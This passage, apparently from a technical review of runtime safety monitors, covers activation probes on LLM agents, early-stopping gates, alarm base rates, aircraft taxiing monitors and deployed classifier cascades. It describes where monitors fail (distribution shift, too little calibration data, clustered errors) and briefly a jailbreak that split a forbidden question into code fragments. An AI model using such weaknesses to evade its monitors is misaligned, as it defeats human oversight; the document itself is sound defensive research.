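| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average over the request | 100 | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
| Browser agent | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

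Adding activations improved detection in the first two settings. For high-stakes requests at the 5% budget, a monitor that read only the text detected 38% of cases, and one that used both text and activations detected 64%. For refusals, the figures were 61% and 72%. On AgentDojo, adding activations didn't help. Gao had required at least 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it in any setting. The reasons for the shortfall differed and require different remedies.

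The browser agent had only 23 safe calibration cases, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% false-alarm budget or even the 29 needed for 10%. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading, because the monitor was effectively switched off. The remedy here is to collect more safe cases.

More calibration data would not have helped the refusal monitor much at the 5% budget, because the scores of the two groups overlapped. Even when Gao dropped the confidence margin and used a nominal 5% threshold, detection rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%. The monitor needs a score that separates the groups better. Part of the problem may be that training usually optimizes the whole ranking, whereas an alarm uses only the top of it. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal monitor to do well at false-alarm rates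 below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at 5% lowered detection to 57.4%.

Poor separation also explains why the AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases in the test. A few safe cases scored very high, and the monitor's threshold was the second-highest score among the 100 safe calibration cases. No unsafe case scored above it. At the 10% setting, the monitor caught four.

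The main AgentDojo monitor, which reads the last token, had a different problem at 10%. Its threshold should have kept false alarms under 9% with 95% confidence, but 14 of the 75 safe test cases (18.7%) raised one. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%. The likely cause is distribution shift, since the test and calibration tasks were different. More calibration cases from the old tasks or a better ranking would not fix that. *ConfGuard* concludes that calibration data must come from the conditions in which the monitor will run.

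A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate on one group of tasks. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's false-alarm rate on AgentDojo was 2.7%, but both false alarms occurred on tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. The monitor would have been well over budget for anyone using the agent mainly for Slack.

The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on the decision unit, which was a set of ten attempts at a task. When Gao recalibrated the text monitor on first attempts only, it caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 when the unit was all ten attempts. These samples are small, and 38 is below Gao's minimum of 40 unsafe cases. The difference still shows that an operator can't reuse a threshold from a study that counted alarms differently.

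### Stopping doomed episodes early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a working alarm policy around whole episodes, aiming to save compute by stopping agents that were going to fail anyway. They used 800 episodes for each combination of three small language models and two simulated environments, the crafting game TextCraft and the online shop WebShop.

After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe reads the activations at the last token of the agent's action and predicts whether the episode will fail. A gate stops the episode if the score is above that round's threshold. A successful episode has to pass all six gates, so the total share lost depends on how much the gates overlap in the successful episodes they stop. If two gates each pass 98% of successful episodes, together they pass 98% if they stop the same ones and 96% if they stop different ones.

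Ruan and colleagues therefore set the gates jointly:

1. They give each gate a target, such as passing 95% of successful episodes. Its threshold is the lowest at which they can be 95% confident of meeting that target, given the calibration episodes. A target of 100% turns the gate off.
2. They try every combination of six possible targets at six gates, 46,656 in all, on a second set of tasks.
3. They keep the combinations that preserve the desired share of successes with two percentage points to spare, and choose the one that saves the most computation.

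Preserving 90% of successes corresponds to a false-alarm budget of 10% per episode. On new tasks, the gates saved the following shares of the generated tokens:

| Environment and model | Saved when keeping 90% of successes | Saved when keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
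| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |

At the 90% level, this saved between 1.5 and 8.8 times as much as the best single gate. Giving all six gates the same target saved little or nothing. The best moment to stop varies because some failures show up later than others. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe's AUROC was 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third, so strict early gates would have stopped runs that were going to succeed, for little benefit.

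For the same model and environment at the 95% level, the activation probe saved 41.6% of tokens, while a simple monitor of the agent's visible behaviour saved 9.9%. However, the team obtained the activations by replaying recorded episodes and did not measure time or money saved in live use.

The two-point margin in step 3 is only a rule of thumb. In a separate check on TextCraft, up to 4 of 20 repetitions kept fewer successes than promised with the margin, compared with up to 12 without it. For a formal guarantee, the operator has to freeze the gates and test them on new successful episodes. By the derivation above, even if every episode survives, 114 successes support a promise of about 97.4%, while 98% takes 149 and 99% takes 299. Failed episodes don't count, so an agent that succeeds half the time needs about 600 runs for the 99% promise.

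When successes are scarce, the gates stop almost nothing. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 episodes, and the gates saved just 2.4% of tokens at the 95% level. Ruan and colleagues rightly consider this a safe failure when the goal is to save computation. It would be dangerous in a Simplex system, because a monitor that raises no alarm for lack of data leaves the untrusted controller in charge. Until there is enough data to set a threshold, the fallback should keep control or each risky action should require approval.

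### When unsafe tasks are rare

A monitor that keeps to its budget can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are unsafe. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5% and detects 64% of unsafe tasks, the share that Gao's joint monitor achieved for high-stakes requests at the 5% budget. Then:

- of the 9,990 safe tasks, about 500 raise an alarm;
- of the 10 unsafe tasks, about 6.4 raise an alarm.

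Only about 1 alarm in 79 is real. If each takes ten minutes to review, someone spends 84 hours finding six unsafe tasks, and three or four others slip through. In general, if a share π of tasks is unsafe, D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, F matters far more than D. In the example, even perfect detection would make only 1 alarm in 51 real. Gao's joint monitor raised false alarms on 0.7% of its safe test cases, well inside its budget, and at that rate about 1 alarm in 11 would be real. Operators can also pass alarms to a slower, more careful second check.

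Serious faults may be much rarer than one in a thousand. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding runs by its own agents over five months ending in early 2026. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Even on ten million runs, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced half a million alerts. The rate of moderate alerts was below 1 in 10,000, and an operator would need about 30,000 independent safe tasks to certify a false-alarm budget that small.

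### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

Even a correct alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the outcome. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a critic, a small language model that predicts whether an agent is about to fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

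Without the critic, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of questions correctly on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. With the critic, the best variant scored 38.5%. On the 30 tasks of GAIA, a test for general assistants, the same agent's score fell from 47% to 17% at best. Two other agents' scores fell less or stayed the same, but no agent improved on either benchmark.

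Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervention would pay only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the critic did raise success slightly, by 2.8 percentage points. The authors recommend a pilot of this kind before anyone turns on such a monitor.

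Better prediction would not have helped the critic much. For one agent on HotPotQA, all six alarm thresholds tested did worse than no critic. Interrupting that agent at random, equally often, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic and 57% with no interruptions. Even a perfect critic would have added only 4 to 8 points across the three agents. Nearly all the damage on HotPotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and dropped it to try something else. The critic doesn't read activations, but an activation monitor that triggered the same responses would have the same problem.

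*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) also compares its monitor with random alarms. A monitor that withholds suspicious answers will always reduce the number of wrong answers, simply because it lets fewer answers through. Gurram's rule-based monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong. Picking 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the gap reflects chance differences between the two runs, but there was no sign that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

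A fallback that halts the task never turns a failure into a success, so r is zero and halting can only lower the success rate. Halting is therefore justified only by the harm it prevents. In the example with 10,000 tasks, the monitor halts about 78 safe tasks for every unsafe one. Halting that many safe tasks is worth accepting if the unsafe task would have deleted a company's only backups, but not if it would have misfiled a document.

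### Counting accidents instead of errors

To judge such bargains, engineers have to measure what the monitor does to the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures:

- **safety gain**: how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it;
- **residual hazard**: how much less safe the monitored system is than one whose neural network makes no mistakes;
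- **availability cost**: how much of its job the system fails to do because of the monitor.

The safety gain plus the residual hazard equals the hazard that the network's errors would cause without a monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 study of aircraft that land by camera, the network made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3.

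A monitor's results depend on whether engineers count errors or accidents. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke or sun flare in the camera image. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

| What the engineers count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
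|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, although it seems to remove three quarters of the hazard with little downside when judged image by image. A run lasted up to 220 images and ended at the first alarm, so a modest false-alarm rate per image was enough to keep the car parked for most of the test.

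In another of their tests, false alarms made the system less safe. A drone that has lost its position looks for a place to land, and the monitor rejects sites that seem to contain roads or buildings. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured site by site, but only about a third when measured by where the drone came down, because rejecting a good site could send the drone somewhere worse.

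## Bounding missed faults and calculating the safety of the whole loop

A threshold chosen to limit false alarms does not limit missed faults. Showing that the vehicle is safe also requires a limit on missed faults and a calculation of how they affect the vehicle. Two published methods do both for an aircraft that steers along a runway or taxiway by camera. Sinha and colleagues, whose drones always kept a fallback plan ready, set the alarm threshold from recorded faults and prove a lower limit on the probability that a run stays safe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, check the network's neuron values against rules and use measured error rates to calculate how often the aircraft goes wrong.

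### Setting the threshold from recorded faults

The network in Sinha and colleagues' aircraft estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading. Its estimates are never perfect, so the team had to decide how wrong is too wrong. If x is the true state and x̂ the network's estimate, a perception fault occurs when the error

e = x − x̂

falls outside a tolerated set. For the aircraft, this set allows errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. The planner can keep the aircraft safe despite any error within the set. A fault is therefore not yet an accident, but the planner's guarantee ends there, so the alarm has to come no later than the first fault.

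The calibration works as follows:

1. Record many runs in which the aircraft's true position is known.
2. In each run, find the first step with a fault and note the anomaly score at that step. Runs without a fault contribute nothing.
3. Collect these scores in a list A, which has |A| entries.
4. In a new run, count at each step how many scores in A are higher than the current one. If that number is k, raise the alarm when

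(k + 1)/(|A| + 1) ≤ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted share of missed faults. The full procedure also breaks ties at random.

With 99 recorded faults and δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when k is at most 94, which puts the threshold at the fifth-lowest recorded score. If a new fault comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor can miss it only if it lands in the lowest five, which has a 5% probability. Other numbers of faults may not divide evenly, so the theoretical bound includes an extra 1/(|A| + 1) for rounding.

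Scores within a run are correlated, so the calibration again keeps only one score per run, here the score at the first fault. A monitor that misses the fault must have raised no alarm at that step. An earlier alarm would only have started the fallback sooner, so the probability of a miss is at most the probability that this score is below the alarm threshold. The bound requires the runs to be independent of each other but allows dependence between steps within a run.

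### From missed faults to a safety probability

If the alarm comes in time, the fallback plan keeps the aircraft within its limits whatever the network does afterwards. Only a missed fault can lead to a violation, so the limit on missed faults becomes a limit on unsafe runs. The end-to-end theorem of Sinha and colleagues reads

Pr(the whole run is safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it measures how far the distribution of faults the monitor is exposed to in use has shifted from the distribution in the calibration runs.

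With δ = 0.05, 99 recorded faults and no shift, the guarantee is 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.94. If TV is 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.84. A shift of that size could arise if one fault in ten were of a new kind, such as fog at an airport where all the calibration runs were in clear air or rain. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which the monitor misses all the new faults.

TV can't be calculated from the calibration data, and Sinha and colleagues note that a tight bound on it requires further assumptions. They instead make it zero by design. The weather and other conditions must come from the same distribution in calibration and in use. The planner must also be the same, since a different one would take the aircraft to different places and produce different faults. During calibration, a supervisor program with access to the aircraft's true position triggers the fallback at the first fault,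 which also makes it safe to collect the faults.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because the proof assumes that every run contains a fault. If only a third of runs do, a missed-fault rate of 6% means that about 2% of all runs contain a missed fault. But the 94% figure, like the weaker of the two false-alarm guarantees, is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 99 recorded faults, there is a 28% chance that the chosen threshold's true missed-fault rate is above 6%.

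The guarantee covers a single run. If 6% of runs were unsafe, an aircraft would have a 46% chance of at least one unsafe run in ten runs. Stronger guarantees need more recorded faults, because the total risk can't go below 1/(|A| + 1). A guarantee of 99.9% takes at least 1,000 faults, even with a perfect score and no shift. If there are too few faults for the promised risk, the procedure always raises the alarm. This is a better default for a safety switch than the behavior of Gao's browser monitor, which had too little data and never raised an alarm.

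The bound holds for any anomaly score, including one computed from activations, but a poor score causes false alarms. With δ = 0.05, a score unrelated to faults would have to raise the alarm at about 95% of steps. An operator who wants to limit both missed faults and false alarms therefore has to set the threshold on either faulty or fault-free data and check it on the other. If no threshold meets both limits, the monitor needs a better score.

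### The test in a flight simulator

Sinha and colleagues tested their method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. The aircraft taxis at about 5 metres per second and must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Its fallback is to brake to a stop. The team trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings only. When rain began partway through a demonstration, the network's estimates went wrong at once, and without a monitor the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

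In the main test, one run in three included a disturbance. The seven kinds of disturbance included darkness, rain, snow and motion blur, and each began after 13 to 19 seconds and built up over 5 seconds. The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on clear mornings reconstructs a snowy runway badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. The autoencoder takes the camera image as its input and ignores the activations of the network that guides the aircraft, so it is not an activation monitor.

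The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 new ones. The missed-fault rate stayed within the theoretical limit at every setting. False alarms (stops in runs without a fault) were close to zero even with a total risk limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have left the runway, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

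These are good results for so little calibration data, but the test conditions favored the monitor. The calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather, so the TV term was zero. The disturbances also changed much of the image, the kind of change an autoencoder detects best. An activation monitor would need its own test, especially on inputs that look normal but produce a wrong estimate.

The paper doesn't give the number of recorded faults. If every disturbed run produced one, there were about 33, and the term 1/(|A| + 1) was about 3%. That would use up more than half of a 5% risk limit, even if the monitor missed no faults. Reducing the term to 1% would take 99 recorded faults, or about 300 runs at the same rate.

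As with false alarms, a low overall miss rate can hide a high rate in one group. If all seven disturbances cause faults equally often, a monitor could miss 35% of the faults in snow, catch all the others, and still miss only 5% overall. A separate guarantee for each disturbance would need enough faults of each kind, and 33 faults split seven ways leaves only about five per disturbance.

### A guard made of neuron rules

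Păsăreanu and colleagues studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates the same two quantities from a camera image. Their guard checks the activations against rules on neuron values, like those Gopinath and colleagues mined with Prophecy. If the check fails, the system discards the estimate and takes a new image. After ten failures in a row, it aborts.

The team divided the possible headings into three ranges and counted an estimate as correct if it fell in the right one. Their results on 11,108 labelled images imply the following counts:

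| | Guard accepts | Guard rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading correct | 6,935 | 840 | 7,775 |
| Heading wrong | 2,190 | 1,143 | 3,333 |
| Total | 9,125 | 1,983 | 11,108 |

The guard accepts 82.1% of the images, and accuracy rises from 70% on all images to 76% on the accepted ones. It rejects 10.8% of the images with correct headings (the false-alarm rate) and accepts 65.7% of those with wrong headings (the missed-fault rate). Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 595 wrong headings, roughly half as many as the guard caught, so the neuron values do carry information about errors.

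A single wrong heading rarely takes an aircraft off a taxiway, because the next correct one steers it back. A guard with such a high missed-fault rate can therefore still be useful, and its benefit depends on how errors combine over time.

### The aircraft as a Markov chain

To calculate this, the team modelled the aircraft as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) builds on the model and describes its states. Five strips across the taxiway, each 3.2 metres wide, combine with the three ranges of heading to give 15 states. The aircraft is in an error state if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course, and it cannot leave that state.

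A confusion matrix takes the place of the camera and the network. This is a table that counts how often the network gave each answer in each true state. If C(s, y) is the number of images from state s for which the network answered y, the model sets the probability of that answer to

α(y | s) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′), summed over all answers y′.

For example, if the dataset has 100 images of a centred aircraft, and the network places 90 of them in the centre and 10 to the left, the model uses 90% and 10% whenever the aircraft is centred. The controller g turns each answer into a steering command, and the dynamics f give the next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore

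P(s, s′) = Σ α(y | s), summed over all answers y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability of reaching the error state. The method doesn't require analysing the network itself, so it works for a network of any size.

A simplified model of the aircraft shows how this works. In this model, the aircraft is either in the centre of the taxiway or off to one side. A correct answer brings it to the centre and a wrong one moves it one place outwards, so two wrong answers in a row take it off the taxiway. If it starts in the centre and 10% of answers are wrong, the probability of leaving the taxiway is 1% after two moves and 1.9% after three. A guard that halves the error rate to 5% cuts these probabilities to about a quarter, 0.25% and 0.49%, because leaving takes two errors in a row.

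Păsăreanu and colleagues published their error probabilities only as curves, but they also published the chain. Working through it by hand for three moves gives:

| Error within three moves | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Aircraft turns too far | 1.71% | 0.76% |

The guard more than halves both probabilities, although it raises accuracy by only six percentage points. The risk is still more than 1% after three moves, and taxiing on a real taxiway takes many more. Watson and colleagues calculated an error probability of about 31% over 40 moves for a similar model without a guard. They warn that such figures come from a coarse model and should be taken with "a grain of salt".

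### When errors come in runs

The chain treats two images of an aircraft in the same state as independent random draws, even if the camera took them a fraction of a second apart. The calculated benefit of the guard relies on this independence, because the system responds to a failed check by taking another image.

Assuming that the checks are independent makes the abort almost irrelevant. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Suppose instead that it rains 15.2% of the time, and that the guard rejects 90% of images in the rain and 5% in dry weather. The average is still 17.9%, but the probability of ten failures in a row is now 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, in the rain, and 5.3% over all weather. The aircraft would abort more than a million times as often as it would if the checks were independent.

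Frequent aborts in the rain are a nuisance but need not be dangerous if the aircraft can stop where it is. Wrong headings that the guard accepts are more serious. In the example with two positions, suppose all the wrong answers fall on one day in ten, when a low sun dazzles the camera. The average error rate is still 10%, but the aircraft now leaves the taxiway on 10% of days instead of 1.9%.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) found in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* that the errors of an early version of TaxiNet came in runs. They simulated more than 4,000 half-minute journeys with random weather, times of day and starting positions, some well off the centreline. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of the journeys. It consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, and it veered off completely where another runway crossed.

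On clear afternoons its performance rose and fell for no obvious reason. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at those times. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed journeys using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met its requirement every time. The network's errors had therefore caused the failures. An error caused by a shadow or a crossing can last as long as that feature stays in view, because an image taken a moment later would still show it.

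Retraining on more varied images reduced runway departures to 0.6% in the best version, but that version still couldn't handle the crossing. A confusion matrix averages the crossing with hundreds of metres of ordinary runway, so it can make a place where the network nearly always fails look like a small risk everywhere.

### What each method assumes

The methods treat correlation in different ways, but both depend on conditions staying the same.

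| | Sinha and colleagues | Păsăreanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Runs with known true positions, including enough faults | Labelled images for every position and heading |
| Steps within a run | May be correlated in any way | Each image is an independent draw, given the state |
| Conditions in use | Same mix of environments as in calibration, or a penalty of unknown size | Same mix of images as in the dataset |
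| Response to an alarm | A checked plan that uses only reliable sensors | A new image, then an abort after ten failures |
| Result | A proven lower limit on the safety of one run | An estimate of how likely each error is |

Sinha and colleagues' method needs far weaker assumptions about what happens during a run, so rain that lasts from start to finish is not a problem. However, separate runs can still be correlated. A hundred runs on the same wet afternoon are not a hundred independent samples of the weather, and they provide almost no information about snow. The method also relies on a correct model of the aircraft and a planner that keeps a fallback plan available, and it would be much harder to apply to a system with neither.

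Păsăreanu and colleagues don't need a recorded run for each fault, and their model shows which errors matter. A monitor that catches the errors that push an aircraft outwards but misses many harmless ones would do well in their model, even though it would do badly in a simple count of missed faults. But they treat the measured frequencies as exact and leave no margin for conditions that differ from the dataset.

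### Letting the conditions change

Watson and colleagues replaced the single set of conditions with two by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and building a separate confusion matrix for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft in a dark image was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network reported the right position but a turn to one side in 621 images, and got both right in only 499.

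They then calculated the probability of an error over 40 moves without a guard. In the table, the lighting can change after 20 moves, and the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of an error, at worst |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

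The pooled model samples the lighting anew at every move, although real lighting does not switch between day and night within seconds. Its estimate is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. An operator who relied on it would not learn that the most useful precaution is to avoid taxiing by camera in the dark.

We can still limit the risk without knowing the order in which light and dark will come. Suppose the probability of an error in a period of 20 moves is at most ε in either lighting, and that this remains true at the start of every later period. The probability of an error within k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated checks. Watson and colleagues proved this for TaxiNet with ε = 0.306. The limit is 31% for one period, 52% for two and 97% for ten, so it soon becomes too weak to be useful. For bright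 light alone, they proved it with ε = 0.01 for suitable starting positions, which gives a limit of under 10% for ten periods.

Dividing the data by lighting makes the independence assumption more plausible, but the images within each type of lighting are still assumed to be independent draws. The moving shadow that Fremont and colleagues found occurs in bright light, so it would need a condition of its own, and a designer can add conditions only for causes that somebody has identified.

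*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses two other weaknesses, limited data and a coarse grid. If a detector misses the obstacle in 5 of 100 images, the best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The paper's model therefore gives each move a range of probabilities, and the model checker searches for the worst combination. The coarse grid is a problem because an obstacle at the near edge of a cell may be much easier to detect than one at the far edge. The paper uses logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a curve to yes/no data, to estimate how the detection rate changes within each cell.

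They prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability, meaning it does not overstate the system's safety. They tested it on a car with automatic emergency braking, using both an artificial detector and the neural network YOLO11 in a driving simulator. Their models were conservative in these tests, while simpler ones were not. The same treatment would make the TaxiNet calculation more trustworthy, since some cells of a confusion matrix contain only a handful of images. Wider ranges would still not account for a change to weather that the data did not include.

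*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), by several of the researchers behind the TaxiNet guard, derives a monitor from the safety rule. The method analyses the system without the network and computes the weakest condition on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, meaning the one that forbids no more than it has to. At runtime, a monitor checks the outputs against this condition, without using activations. The condition is much closer to a Simplex switching condition than a neuron rule is, because it comes from a model of the system rather than from past correlations.

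## Running the monitor live: timing, second checks and model updates

On a running system, whether an alarm comes in time depends on when the monitor reads the activations, how long the score takes to compute, and what else has to happen before control switches. The safety calculations so far do not account for late alarms.

### When to read the score

A language-model monitor can read activations before the reply, during it, or just before the agent uses a tool. Gao treats this timing as part of any claim about a monitor. An early reading leaves more time to respond, but some faults aren't visible yet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's Claude models that scattered a forbidden question through a computer program in harmless-looking fragments. These attacks often became detectable only when the model began its reply and put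 the fragments together. The paper's probe therefore gives a score at every token of the reply.

For an agent, the most important monitor reading comes after the model has written a tool call and before any software carries it out. The software has to hold the call until the score arrives. If it saves time by running the call and the monitor at once, a payment, for example, may go through before the monitor raises an alarm.

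Scoring a reply as it appears makes training harder, because each label covers a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless chemistry question, and one later turns to making a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in a conversation the weight

w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s), summed over all positions s,

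where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm dominates the training loss. That is appropriate here, since a single alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

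### What the score costs

A linear probe takes little compute even when it reads every layer. Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 377,000 operations per token for a 46-layer model.

Attention probes look more expensive, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that the monitor can update the score without going back. If A is the weighted average so far, Z the total weight so far, and the new token has value v and weight w, the new average is

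A + (v − A) · w/(Z + w).

If the running average A is 1 and the total weight Z is 9, adding a value v = 6 with weight w = 1 raises the average to 1.5. The monitor stores only two numbers, A and Z, for each set of weights, however long the text is.

Running many probes at once can still slow a server down. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 beside Gemma-2-9B on a single graphics processor. When the probes read only the last token at one layer, every type added little overhead. When they read all layers and tokens, the server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput with the logic circuits, but only 66–81% with small neural networks and conventional feature classifiers. Those two types also used more than a quarter of the memory the server needs for the text it is processing.

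For a safety switch, the slowest tokens matter more than the average. With eight requests arriving per second, the circuits increased the 99th-percentile token delay by 5.5%, the neural networks by 23.7% and the feature classifiers by 95.5%. Many of the probes in this test were random stand-ins, so it measured overhead and not accuracy.

### One alarm or several in a row

Even if a score takes only a millisecond to compute, the switch can come late if the operator waits for more evidence. Suppose the car from the earlier examples has a monitor that makes ten checks per second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them. If one alarm is enough to switch control, nearly every one-minute drive includes a needless stop. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces needless stops, but each extra check adds 0.1 seconds to the delay Δ in the stopping-distance formula.

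| Alarms in a row | Fault-free minutes with a needless stop, independent checks | The same, false alarms in bursts of five | Distance needed at a speed of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | about 70% | 2.41 |
| 2 | 5.8% | about 70% | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.06% | about 70% | 3.29 |
| 6 | almost none | none | 4.76 |

Waiting for a third alarm looks well worth the delay if the checks are independent, but in practice false alarms tend to cluster. The third column assumes that the same 1% of checks give false alarms, but in separate half-second bursts, perhaps because a patch of sunlight crosses the camera's view. In that case, waiting for two or three alarms achieves nothing. Waiting for six works, but the car needs almost twice the distance.

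The distances also assume that a real fault raises the alarm at every check. If each check independently has only an 80% chance of raising it, getting three alarms in a row takes 4.8 checks on average and sometimes many more. The operator then has to allow for a longer delay or accept more missed faults.

Calibration on whole runs handles the bursts, provided it uses the same rule as the live monitor. If the rule requires three alarms in a row, the operator takes the lowest score in each group of three consecutive checks and records the highest of these for the run. For scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the operator records 0.5, or 0.9 if the rule requires only one alarm.

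A moving average also dampens isolated high scores, but unlike a strict count, it doesn't start again from zero after one low score. One version that Kramár and colleagues tested adds half of the new score to half of the old average. After a row of zeros, a single score of 8 raises the average to 4 and a second raises it to 6, so it takes two in a row to cross a threshold of 5. Cunningham and colleagues also use a moving average in live operation, and found that training without any smoothing let more attacks through.

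### Calling a slower, more accurate check

An alarm can also call a second monitor that is too expensive to run all the time. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
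| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the last system, a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system ran on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the classifier, and the system flagged about 50. Refusing every exchange that the probe sent to the classifier would have caused about 110 times as many refusals.

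Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests from the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. Compared with the first row of the table, the drop is about a third, and the two-classifier system refused slightly fewer requests than the one with the probe. The probe's main benefit is that it takes little computation. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the computation that the guarded model needs.

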